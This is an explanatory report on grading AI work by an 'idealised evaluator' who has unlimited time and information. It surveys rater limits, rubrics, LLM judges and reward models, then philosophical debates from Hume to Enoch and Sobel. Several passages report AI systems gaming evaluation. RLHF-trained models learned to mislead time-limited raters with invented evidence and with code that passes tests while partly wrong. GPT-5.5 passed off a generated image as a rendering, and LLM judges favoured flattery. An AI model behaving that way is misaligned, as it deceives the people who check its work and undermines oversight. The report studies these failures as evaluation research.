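# Grading AI by an idealised evaluator: what the standard means, whether it can be defined, and who sets its weights

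## What does it mean to grade AI by an idealised evaluator?

An idealised evaluator is a hypothetical person who judges an AI system's work with unlimited time, every useful tool and all the relevant information. Some researchers propose a standard under which an output is as good as this person would finally judge it to be. They propose it because much of what people now ask AI to do, such as writing a report or planning a project, has no answer key, and the people who judge the results are often short of time and sometimes wrong.

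### How people grade AI now

Some AI work needs no judge. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a program that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it returns anything other than 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost everyone recognises a picture of a bus, though few could write down what makes it one. An idealised evaluator would be most useful for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

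On fuzzy tasks, grading begins with raters, the people who score or compare AI outputs. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from each occupation compared unlabelled work by humans and AI models, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test built on freelance projects, evaluators had at most 20 minutes to decide whether an AI's work was as good as a human's.

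Raters often score an output against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics that range from a few separately scored qualities to checklists of yes-or-no items.

When several people rate the same item, evaluators usually merge the ratings into a gold label, a single rating that they treat as correct when checking other ratings. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report that most researchers use only one to five raters per item, and that keeping only the most popular answer hides how much the raters disagreed.

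An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that replaces the rater. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes this from simpler automation. Software can check the arithmetic of a drug dose against a fixed rule, but a person or a model has to interpret a doctor's note to decide whether it captured what mattered in the visit.

A reward model also predicts raters' verdicts, but developers use it to train another model. In the procedure *VRM* (2026) describes, developers collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, train the reward model to score the preferred response higher, and then adjust the language model to earn high scores while staying close to the original model. The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

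Gold labels, LLM judges and reward models all depend on judgments that people made in limited time. Suppose the raters of a fluent report all miss a wrong figure. The gold label will then miss it too, an LLM judge that also misses it will look accurate, and a reward model will pass the oversight on to the next system. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe agreement with gold labels as the standard evidence that a judge works, but such agreement cannot reveal an error that the judge and the gold label share.

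### The verdict after unlimited time

One response is that the raters' verdicts were never the evaluation target, which is the quantity an evaluation is supposed to measure, not the method of measuring it. Huyen points out that a coherent summary of a book is hard to check because the checker may have to read the book first. A rater who has not read it can still give a score, but the score she would give after reading it is a better candidate for the target. The score she would give after also checking the facts and arguing with someone who disagreed is better still. Her considered verdict is what she would conclude after much more thought and checking than ordinary rating allows. The idealised evaluator is the rater we would get if that thought and checking were taken to their limit.

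The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this standard in *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital. He imagined a machine, Arthur, that chooses each action by estimating the rating that a person, Hugh, would give it "if he considered it at length". In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano noted that a formal version would still have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection".

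Ordinary evaluation already uses milder forms of the idea. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the answers a rater gives from her stable answers, which she would consistently endorse if she did the task carefully, and they take the stable answers as their target. This idealises very little, since it removes only the rater's lapses of attention and keeps the person and the instructions the same. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) went a step further in practice by having AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores.

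### Four choices

"What would an ideal judge conclude?" sounds like one question, but it has no answer until somebody has settled four things: who judges, under what improved conditions, what question they answer, and how their verdicts combine. In symbols:

*S*(*x*) = *A* over all *r* in *R* of *V*(*r*, *I*, *q*, *x*)

Here *x* is the AI's output and *R* is the group of people whose judgement counts. *V* is the verdict that each person *r* in *R* would reach on *x* when answering the question *q* under the improved conditions *I*. The aggregation rule *A* combines these verdicts into a single score, *S*(*x*). The notation is this report's own.

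Suppose a town council is thinking of closing the high street to cars and asks an AI for a brief. The council gets two. In brief A the AI recommends closing the street to cars all day while buses keep running. In brief B it recommends closing the street only from late morning to mid-afternoon and keeping a few parking bays outside the pharmacy. Both are well written, and the council wants to know which is better.

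*Who judges (R).* The group might be transport engineers, the councillors, everyone who lives in the town, or everyone who uses the street. Someone must still choose the group even if its members have unlimited time to deliberate. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, as stating that they were "aligning to our preferences". Agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time was one ground for rejecting a prospective rater. With more time, those raters might reach different verdicts, but they would still be people OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers.

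*Under what conditions (I).* The idealisation is the specified change from the actual rater to the hypothetical one. "Unlimited time, every tool, all the facts" combines several changes, and a rater could have one without the others. For example, a rater with unlimited time but no access to the council's records may never find an error in them. It is also unclear where the list should stop. Most people would want to correct a shopkeeper's false belief about where her customers park, but fewer would want to remove her attachment to her own shop, though someone might call that a bias too. Changing what a rater knows is easier to defend than changing what she cares about, and a loose specification can allow both.

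*What question (q).* Brief A might be more accurate while brief B recommends the better plan, and either might do more to help the councillors make up their own minds. Small differences in the question's wording matter. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?", which invites a rater to stand in for the company, with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which asks her to report on other people. Vague instructions may lead to rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of an item is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a form that offers only "Yes" and "No". A careful rater who finds both answers reasonable still has to tick one, and taking more care won't help her choose.

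*How verdicts combine (A).* Majority vote, an average, and a rule that protects whoever would lose most can each pick a different winner from the same set of verdicts. A single judge who combines several criteria faces the same problem. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within twelve words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer passes a different two. If the first answer's two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the second's 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so it does not determine a winner, however carefully anyone applies it.

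Anyone who trains a model on human feedback already makes three of these choices when they select raters, word the instructions and aggregate the answers. Coyne lists all three among the decisions that designers face, and finds that designers often explain their decisions only partly or not at all. Grading by an idealised evaluator still requires all of those decisions, as well as the choice of *I*.

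### Three difficulties on one high street

The council's raters might disagree about the two briefs or feel unsure. Their doubts could have different sources, and extra time and information help with some much more than with others.

In brief A, the AI puts the street's traffic at 6,000 vehicles a day and cites the council's own survey, but the survey's figure is 16,000. A rater with twenty minutes may well not open the survey, but one with a free week and a copy of the file will find the discrepancy, as will anyone else who looks. This is the best case for the idealised evaluator, because the mistake is real and findable, and nobody who has found it will go on defending the number.

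No document contains next year's shop sales. In brief A the AI forecasts that sales will rise after the closure, and in brief B that a full closure would cut them. More study can improve the forecasts but can't reveal the actual figure. Waiting only partly helps, because the town will carry out at most one of the plans and will never see what sales would have been in the same year under the other.

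Whoever specifies *I* therefore has to decide whether "all the relevant facts" includes facts about the future. If it does, the evaluator grades by results, and a careful forecast will score badly if an unforeseeable recession ruins it. If it does not, she grades the forecast on the evidence available at the time. Christiano's writing on Arbital favours something close to the second standard. He imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He argues that to train the AI to choose well, the evaluator only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows, and to think about it for at least as long as the AI can. She need not know where the diamond is, so the AI can deserve full marks for picking the empty box. Christiano saw an advantage in this approach, since judging one action this way takes far less reflection than judging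 how good an entire future would be.

Even if the traffic count were corrected and everyone accepted the same sales forecast, the town might still be divided. Shopkeepers whose customers come by car prefer brief B. Bus users prefer brief A, which would give them a faster journey all day. Disabled residents who need a car to stop close to the door would lose a good deal under brief A, and brief B gives them only a few bays. These groups can disagree without anyone being wrong about the facts. More reflection might change some minds, and a bus user who spent a day with a neighbour in a wheelchair might well come to prefer brief B, but the facts don't guarantee that everyone will agree. The combined verdict depends on the stakeholder weights, meaning how much each group's values count, and a traffic survey can't determine those weights.

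An experiment by Pan and colleagues shows the same gap. They gave LLM judges exact scores on five criteria and told them to declare no winner if each response beat the other on at least one criterion. Six models running without step-by-step reasoning named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. Three models with reasoning switched on, tested on a complete grid of possible score patterns, broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. Extra reasoning nearly eliminated the mistakes in following the rule, but it could not resolve the conflicts, because the judges were never given the information needed to pick a winner. The underlying tasks were simple ones such as arithmetic and unit conversion, so we can't infer much about town planning from the error rates, but extra reasoning can't supply missing information there either.

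In practice the sources of doubt are mixed together, and a score alone doesn't show which of them produced it. Baig and colleagues read the transcripts of their researchers' discussions and found that some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal the first time, as in the traffic count example. Others were substantive disputes about how well a technique would work, which are more like the shop sales example. Either kind of disagreement could produce the same gap between two researchers' scores.

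### Why the standard attracts people

The appeal of an idealised evaluator is clearest against the two simplest alternatives. One is to define quality as whatever actual raters approve of. Under that definition, the wrong traffic count doesn't make brief A worse unless someone notices it, and it is hard to explain what a rater who missed it got wrong. It is also a bad definition to train on. Bowkis and colleagues, writing about research done by AI agents, argue that training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

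The other alternative is to treat quality as a fact independent of human judgement. Raters can then be mistaken, but everyone could also stay mistaken however much they learned. A brief might be excellent in a way that no person could ever appreciate, and it is hard to see how a council could use such a standard or why it should want to.

The idealised evaluator seems to avoid both problems. A rater is wrong when her verdict differs from the one she would reach under better conditions, and under those conditions she would recognise the mistake herself. Philosophers used the same approach to define a person's own good long before anyone applied it to AI. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible, so the marriage would not benefit her. On the accounts that Sobel defends,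 what is good for her depends on what she would want if she understood what each option would really be like. He traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, whose test for comparing two options was to ask people fully acquainted with both. For Sobel, the reason to add information is that it gives the judge a more accurate grasp of what she is choosing between. There is a similar reason to want better-informed judges for the high street, where most of the people comparing the briefs have never seen the survey and few have travelled the street both on a bus and in a wheelchair.

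Whether this approach works for AI outputs depends on questions that the definition leaves open. How far do real raters fall short of their own considered verdicts? Does the ideal verdict make brief A good, or is it only reliable evidence that brief A was already good? Would a thousand idealised evaluators agree with one another, and would even one of them give the same verdict twice? If a different choice of *R*, *I*, *q* or *A* can make brief B win, who has the right to choose? How could anyone estimate a verdict that nobody will ever give, let alone train a model on it?

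## How far do real raters' verdicts fall short of considered ones?

No study has given raters unlimited time, so nobody has measured the full gap between ordinary verdicts and ideal ones. Researchers have instead compared ordinary ratings with the best substitutes they could find, such as answers from untimed readers, larger sets of tests, and solutions that experts later corrected. Ordinary ratings fall short mainly because raters lack time, expertise or the right tools, or because an answer's style sways them. Unlimited time would directly fix only the first of these problems.

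### Too little time

Even a careful evaluation can leave raters little time. The *Remote Labor Index* contains 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, animations and floor plans, each with a brief and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours. Evaluators decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the AI's version. They had up to 20 minutes for this and took 11.4 on average. When they compared two AI versions with each other, they had up to 30 minutes and took 17.4 on average.

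In 2025 this was usually enough, because much of the AI work was obviously bad. Some agents submitted corrupted files, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes. Evaluators had instructions to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Two of the researchers audited every success. They also re-evaluated a random sample of 50 projects and found no case where an evaluator had wrongly rejected the AI's work.

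But a short inspection supports a rejection better than it supports an acceptance. One fatal flaw is enough to reject a floor plan, and it may take five minutes to find. Accepting the plan means only that the evaluator found no such flaw in the time she spent, and a longer look might reveal one. This mattered little when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for the model of that name at its "high" effort setting, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, 41.3% would be about 99 acceptances, so the score now depends far more on verdicts that a time limit makes less reliable.

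The researchers predicted that better AI work would take longer to judge and that evaluators would agree on it less often. Their reported agreement of 94.4% comes from a period when nearly every project failed, and evaluators who rejected every project unseen would have agreed 100% of the time. When evaluators compared two AI versions, which is a harder judgment, they agreed on 56.9% of three-way choices, against 33% by chance. Longer inspection might settle some of those disagreements, but careful people can also continue to disagree.

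A score on this index therefore measures how often an AI's work passes a short inspection by trained people who are trying to think like a client. This is useful to know because many real clients look no harder. But the score doesn't measure how well the work performs in use. The researchers excluded types of work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation, and a builder might find a problem in a floor plan that no reviewer would notice in 20 minutes. The score also doesn't show whether a model would meet a different standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Because the two tests used different tasks as well as different standards, comparing their results doesn't show how much the standard matters.

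Time limits do more harm when developers train a model on hurried people's verdicts. The best-known demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), uses models that are now long out of date. The researchers gave people three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. They checked these verdicts against the choices of three to five untimed readers for each passage and an average of 34 tests for each program. They describe the true standard as what untimed experts typically establish, which makes it a modest version of the idealised evaluator.

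After RLHF, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14.3 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the work was barely more often correct. In one of the reading set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Evaluators there were wrong 58.5% of the time overall, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points.

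In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, to imitate people in a pilot study who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong. In the reading task, it learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Training on hurried verdicts can therefore widen the gap between them and careful ones, so the gap can't be measured once and subtracted as a fixed error. The experiment didn't give the same evaluators more time, so it doesn't show how much of the gap time alone would close.

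### When checking reversed the grade

Physics provides a cleaner case of more checking changing a verdict. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research calculations with known answers. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. They then graded AI agents by comparing the agents' final numbers with the specialists' answers.

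At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several of the problems wrong. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In each of these cases, Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

This case isolates the effect of more careful checking, because the problems and the specialists were the same and nobody's values had any bearing on the number. When the specialists checked more carefully, they corrected their own work. Their original mistake was the same kind as the wrong traffic count in brief A, but it was in the answer key, so anyone who had treated that key as a gold label would have marked the AI down for a correct answer.

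Only the apparent errors got a second look, so a mistake that Astra shared with a specialist would have gone unnoticed. An idealised evaluator would also check the cases where Astra and the specialist agreed.

The wording of two other problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one number was defensible. Chandra and colleagues adjusted the answer key to allow for the conventions the agents had chosen. This is rating indeterminacy in a field where answers are usually exact, and more checking would not have removed it.

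### Too little expertise

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) observed in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that people often spot slips in a calculation when they return to it. But experts often have to work out the solution in detail themselves before they can see where a long chain of reasoning fails. Checking may then take as long as doing the work, and it requires the same skills. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems.

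Whoever specifies the idealisation has to say whether unlimited time includes time for an education. A rater who can only reread the answer won't gain much expertise, however long she has. If she can go back to university, she may eventually become a specialist, but her training will also have changed how she judges. Someone who wants to know what ordinary residents would think of a street plan might not want to ask residents who have spent ten years becoming transport engineers.

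Written instructions are a cheaper substitute for training, but they leave things out. The *Remote Labor Index* tried detailed rubrics for each project and found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap on a much larger scale, training models to predict 42 kinds of real judgement, such as which academic papers win prizes and which jokes readers upvote. Some models could use only written criteria and simple programs, while others also learned directly from the texts and the verdicts.

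The second group predicted better in every field. Written criteria could account for at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The rest may not all be expertise, since upvotes and citations may also follow fashion. But a layperson with a checklist and unlimited time would still miss whatever part of it is expertise.

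### Missing tools

One project in the index asks for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update on the index, describes it as a fake. GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A rater who could open the 3D file would probably see the problem within minutes, but one who had only the picture might not be sure even after a year of studying it.

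The human evaluators had a viewer that opened dozens of file types. The Center for AI Safety also built an LLM judge that was supposed to inspect the files in real applications, and tuned it so that its overall acceptance rate on work by four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge accepted far too many projects by two newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's (humans accepted 6.25%) and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's (humans accepted 8.33%). The Center's explanation is that AI agents are still poor at operating professional software, so a judge with access to the right program may fail to use it. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, so it was still useful for comparing models, though not for measuring how often they succeeded.

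This is also a more recent warning about the problem that Wen and colleagues studied. The judge was a machine and the main difficulty was inspecting the files, but again a judging method that looked sound on earlier work became less reliable on newer models' work.

### Swayed by style

A rater with enough time, knowledge and tools might still prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from an AI with what they reward. It uses a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as whether responses were factual, creative or safe. They then talked to AI models, up to four of which answered the same opening message, and scored each answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 scored responses.

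The survey had no question about length, but of all the features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with the scores. Among answers to the same message, with the other measured features held equal, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with scores 2.14 points lower.

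People who said they cared about a particular quality tended to give higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on it. On average, their stated priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to simple text measures of those qualities, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words used to estimate how informative an answer was. But most of these measures corresponded poorly to what readers perceived, so the mismatch does not establish that people don't know what they want.

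A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake, either. The median response had 57 words, so a longer one may well have told the reader more. Participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, but the study didn't test whether those answers actually were. Some of the preference also seems to be a matter of taste, since people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight.

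Whether more time would change a rater's preference for longer answers depends on the reason for it. If she takes length as a sign that an answer is informative, she can stop relying on it once she has checked the content. If she simply likes longer answers, she may like them just as much after a month, and removing that preference would require a separate decision that it is a bias.

Models trained on raters' choices can have style biases that the raters don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, more of a feature went with slightly less human approval (a correlation of −0.12) but clearly more approval from a reward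 model (+0.36). Across reward models and LLM judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

People and reward models mostly agreed about lists and had similar preferences for flattery, but on vagueness and jargon the reward models went against the human majority more than half the time. LLM judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

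The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. They may often have had good reasons, since a well-organised answer can also be better in other ways. But a reward model can learn to favour the formatting itself, even when the formatted answer is no better in other ways.

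Giving the raters another week would not reliably fix this, because a model can learn the wrong pattern even from good verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained the reward models further on pairs in which the artificially padded, flattering or vague version always lost. This reduced the models' rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

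## Does an ideal judge's verdict make something good, or only detect it?

The comparisons between hurried and careful raters rested on the assumption that the careful verdict was better. That is clearly true when a specialist finds a mistake in her own calculation. It is less clear why a longer look should produce a better verdict on a poem, or on whether a street should put bus users ahead of shopkeepers. Philosophers have argued about this since the eighteenth century, because several of them defined value by what a well-placed judge would approve. They still disagree about whether the judge's approval makes a thing good or only shows that it was already good.

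### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to reconcile the view that beauty belongs to the feelings of the person looking or reading, which seems to make everyone's feelings equally correct, with the view that some preferences are absurd. He thought that calling the minor poet John Ogilby the equal of Milton was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

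Hume's solution was to give some people's feelings more authority than others'. For him, a true judge has good sense, delicacy, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. Each quality prevents a particular failure. For example, a critic without delicacy notices only a work's crudest features, and one who has compared very little will admire trivial things. Hume also wanted critics to read a work more than once, because showy beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Similarly, a rater who likes an answer's headings at first glance might be tired of them by the third reading.

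Hume's unprejudiced critic still considers whom a work was for. When she reads a speech written for a foreign audience, she must put herself in that audience's position, and she must judge any work by how well it serves its purpose. A Humean judge of the high-street briefs would therefore ask how well each brief served this council.

Hume explains delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. Then someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as fine if the cask had stayed full, though harder to prove.

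The key shows that the leather and the iron were there, but not that a hint of leather makes wine worse. For that, Hume relied on a claim about human nature, that certain qualities please people with sound faculties and others displease them. Where people differ because of temperament or age and neither is at fault, he thought no standard could settle the difference. A reader may, for example, love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without making a mistake.

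Hume held that whether someone has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, so people can argue about it with evidence. Such evidence helps us find the judges, but it doesn't tell us why we should follow them. In a 2002 article, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's essay. If I lack the five qualities and enjoy the books I enjoy, why should I care what people so unlike me prefer?

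Levinson's answer was roughly that true judges respond to the works that have lasted across centuries and cultures, so when they prefer a book to my favourite, I have evidence that it offers a more worthwhile experience than my favourite does. This is a good answer for a reader who could learn to enjoy the better book, but a weaker one for a reader who never could. It also treats the judges as guides to something valuable, which leaves open whether their preference makes the book better.

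### From a spectator to an observer

Adam Smith required less of his judge than his friend Hume did. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argued that we assess our own conduct by imagining how a fair and impartial spectator would see it. The spectator needs no special refinement. His advantage over us is that he understands the situation and has nothing to gain from it. A shopkeeper imagines such a spectator when she asks herself how her complaint about brief A would sound to a visitor who has no shop.

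In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth used an ideal judge to define rightness. He proposed that to call an act right is roughly to claim that any ideal observer would approve of it. He gave the observer six traits.

Firth's ideal observer is omniscient about every fact that isn't itself ethical. Firth left out ethical facts because the definition would be circular if the observer approved of an act on the ground that she already knew it was right. Similarly, an idealised evaluator may know every figure about the high street, but she can't be given the fact that brief B is better. The ideal observer is also omnipercipient, meaning that she can picture all those facts vividly and at once, including what each plan would be like for everyone who uses the street.

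The ideal judge is disinterested, so it makes no difference to her that a particular shop is her own. She is dispassionate, so no grudge or affection towards particular people sways her. She is consistent, so she reacts to the same case the same way each time. Otherwise, she is a normal human being.

The usual definition of an idealised evaluator includes the first trait and perhaps the second, but leaves out disinterest and dispassion, so a shopkeeper with a thousand years to think may still favour her own shop. Even the full list of six traits doesn't specify how much a disabled resident's access should count against a quicker bus journey, so the observer's answer must come from her being "otherwise normal", the vaguest of the six.

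### An adviser instead of an example

Firth was defining what is morally right. Applying a similar test to a person's own good, as Sobel does, quickly runs into trouble because the person's fully informed self has different needs. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed instead that a person's good depends on what her idealised self would want her actual self to want in her actual situation. In one of his examples, a traveller with an upset stomach craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His better-informed self need not be thirsty, but would want the traveller to want clear fluids.

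Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, illustrates the same change with a case from the philosopher Michael Smith. A man loses a squash match so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. If the actual man did the same, he might lose control once he got close. A rational adviser would take his temper into account and tell him to leave the court politely.

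The change matters whenever the rater knows far more than the person who will use an answer. Suppose the idealised evaluator has read the council's files and all the research on traffic. She wouldn't want to receive either brief, because she already knows everything in both. If asked which is more interesting, she may choose the one with the denser statistics. Railton's version of the question is which brief she would want these councillors to have, given what they know and the one evening they have to read it. A definition that bores her counts in a brief's favour if the councillors need it.

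Railton's account fits AI grading imperfectly, though, because his adviser is the same person with better information, which is largely why her advice has authority, whereas a rater is somebody else. A rater who dislikes cars may still dislike them after learning everything about the high street, and may want for the councillors whatever leads them to close the road. To keep Railton's rationale, we would have to idealise each councillor or tell the rater to advise in light of the councillors' aims.

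An adviser who cares only about results might also prefer a brief that misleads the councillors into a good decision. For example, she might want it to exaggerate the traffic because she knows they'll underreact to the true figure. If honesty is part of what makes a brief good, the question put to her has to include honesty.

### One verdict, two readings

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) puts ideal observer theories in the same broad family as theories that base morality on God's commands, since both define morality by someone's reactions. So Socrates' question applies to ideal judges too. Does the idealised evaluator prefer brief B because it is better, or is it better because she would prefer it?

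On the detecting reading, the ideal verdict is reliable evidence of a quality the output has independently of the verdict, while on the constituting reading, the verdict makes the output good. The two readings may give the same result for every brief anyone writes, because a perfect detector would never miss. They differ in what explains the verdict, and this has practical consequences.

Suppose the idealised evaluator picks a brief that everyone on the council finds absurd. If her verdict only detects what is good, she may be wrong, as a good thermometer occasionally is, and other evidence could outweigh her verdict. If her verdict makes the brief good, she can't be wrong about it, though the council can still object that somebody specified the wrong judge.

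Neither answer is plausible for every kind of question. Sobel's *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons* (2019) begins with matters of mere taste, such as loving Lagavulin whisky or preferring a room painted eggshell blue to one painted canary yellow. A person has a reason to choose what she favours, and it would be odd to suppose that her liking had detected some superiority in eggshell blue that was there before anyone liked it. It would be just as odd to suppose that anyone's verdict made the number of vehicles on a street 16,000.

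Hume is hard to place. In his story of the wine tasters, the cask really does contain a key, which suggests that good judges detect something, but he also holds that beauty lies in the feeling of the person who judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that concentrating on one late essay, "Of the Standard of Taste", misrepresents how closely his views on taste are tied to the rest of his philosophy. That is a reason not to assign him too confidently to either side.

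### Enoch's watch

In *Why idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch (2005) used the difference between the two readings to attack the one on which the judge's verdict makes something good. He starts with an ordinary case of improving an instrument. If your watch's battery is low, you replace it because a watch with a good battery is more likely to show the right time. That reason makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows.

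Now suppose the watch's reading determined the time. If the hands pointed to ten past four, it would be ten past four. A failing battery could never make the watch wrong, so you would no longer have a reason to replace the battery.

Enoch thinks that someone who accepts the constituting reading is in the same position. This person holds that the judge's response makes things good, but she trusts the judge only after giving the judge more information and more time. She then has to explain what these improvements are for, since on her view there is no independent quality that an uninformed judge might miss. She can't say that they make the judge more likely to be right about how good something is, because that assumes the detecting reading.

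She might say instead that idealised responses give more sensible results. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the glass in front of him contains petrol. A theory that gave him a reason to drink it just because he now wants to would be a bad theory. Enoch agrees that idealising helps here, but he considers it ad hoc. He thinks these theories originally appealed to people because they tied a person's good to what she is actually like. A theorist who starts from that connection, and then brings in an idealised version of the person whenever the results look wrong, needs some reason besides the results.

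Enoch argues that our habit of giving more weight to informed opinions doesn't support the view that an ideal judge's verdict makes something good. People trust informed judges, he says, because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value for those judges to find. He compares the view to an invented theory of religion, in which some atheists define a religious duty as whatever a prophet in ideal conditions would sense to be required. The atheists support their definition by noting that believers listen to prophets. But believers listen because they think prophets have access to God's will, so their habit can't support a theory that leaves God out.

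Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute someone who admits that ordinary thinking assumes independent values but proposes to replace it with something more defensible. This matters for AI because a person who wants to grade briefs by an idealised evaluator may be proposing a target for evaluation rather than reporting what "a good brief" has always meant. She can defend that target on practical grounds, such as that it stops a brief from earning marks for an error nobody noticed. She still owes the council an argument for choosing it over other targets, but Enoch's watch example doesn't show that she can't have one.

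### Ice cream and the right object

In a 2009 reply, Sobel defended the constituting reading more directly, as an account of a person's own good. He agreed with Enoch that idealising must aim at something that already exists, but disagreed about what that is. He thought the added information shows the judge what each option would be like, which is an ordinary fact rather than a fact about value.

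His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the taster cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry for each, and varies the order. The tester can do this without knowing which flavour will win or having a view about which should. The precautions ensure that the taster responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. The tester doesn't have to assume that one flavour was already her favourite independently of her response.

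Sobel argues more generally that if someone would stop wanting a thing once she understood it, then in a sense she never wanted the thing itself, only what she imagined it to be. Informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, so anyone who bases a person's good on her desires already has a reason to prefer the informed ones.

He also doubts that anyone idealises in order to rig the results. A standard complaint about full-information theories is that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wanted a procedure that reliably gave the answers she already favoured would be unlikely to choose one whose results are so hard to know.

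Sobel finds it implausible that these theories must start from actual desires, as Enoch claims. Railton wanted to avoid an account of a person's good that would be "intolerably alienating", and a good can suit you before you want it. People ask locals where to eat without feeling that the advice threatens who they are.

Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, did not accept this reply. He put the challenge broadly, noting that philosophers who think our responses constitute value rarely count all our actual responses, and privilege some of them. The original article had already applied the challenge even to Donald Hubin's theory, which uses no idealised desires and counts only a person's basic desires, those she has for their own sake, together with the facts about how to satisfy them. Enoch replied that even this restriction needs a justification.

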